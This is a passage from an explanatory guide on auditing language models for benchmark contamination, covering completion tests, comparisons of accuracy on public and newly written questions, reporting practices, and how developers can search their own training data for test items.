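An outside auditor can start with the cheap checks and spend most of the budget on new questions:

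1. Compare the benchmark's release date with the model's training cutoff, and ask the developer for any overlap results.
2. Search the web for the items, noting which pages also give the answer.
3. Run a completion test on the longer items. Give the model new questions and passages it certainly knows as controls, and run the test on other developers' models too. If they also complete an item, its ending may simply be easy to guess.
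4. Run one looser test on the benchmark and on several hundred new questions, and correct the flag rate under a range of sensitivities.
5. Compare accuracy on public and new questions of equal difficulty, with altered versions of both if there is money for it.

Only the comparison of accuracies measures score inflation, though the other checks can help to explain a difference if there is one.

As in dataset inference, the new questions have to resemble the old ones. Shihab and colleagues check this by training a classifier on the text alone, and in six of their own comparisons it separated the two sets almost perfectly. Benchmark makers could spare auditors this problem by holding back a random share of the items at release and making it available separately, as *Excess Separability* (2026) proposes. The paper also recommends adding a canary, a unique string that makes copies of the benchmark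 easy to find in training data.

The auditor's report should give each test's result separately, with its threshold, the number of items, the model's refusals and the flag rate on new questions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) advises also reporting the time between the benchmark's release and the training cutoff, and presenting "no contamination detected" as a result limited by the method and the access. For a completion test, the report might say: "The model recited none of the 900 items tested. We do not know what share of seen items it can recite."

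### Checking one's own training data

A developer should search the training data for benchmark items before training, so that she can delete any copies and keep the whole benchmark. The search has to cover every stage of training, including fine-tuning examples that another model wrote. She should search for stems and answers separately, use a special rule for short items, and plant altered copies to measure how many the search misses. Searching by meaning, with a person reading the matches, is most practical for the fine-tuning data.

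Someone who builds on another developer's model also needs that developer's overlap results. Without those results, they are in the same position as an outside auditor for the original model's training.

*MedAgent-R1* draws too strong a conclusion from a fairly thorough check. It reports eight-word overlap of at most 0.24% between the model's fine-tuning data and the test questions of four medical benchmarks. The model also scored 73.0% on 100 new questions that physicians wrote for the study, close to its benchmark average of 75.1%. The paper concludes that these results rule out inflation from memorisation. But the overlap search did not cover the base model's training data, and with 100 questions the model's true accuracy on such material could be anywhere from about 64% to 82%.

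The developer should report which training stages she searched, the matching rule, and the share of planted copies that the search found. She should give the share of test items that matched, separately for matches with and without the answer, and list the matched items so that others can rescore their models. If some copies remained in the training data, she should report accuracy on matched and unmatched items with intervals. If the evaluation has a human baseline, the report should also include which items each annotator reported having seen.
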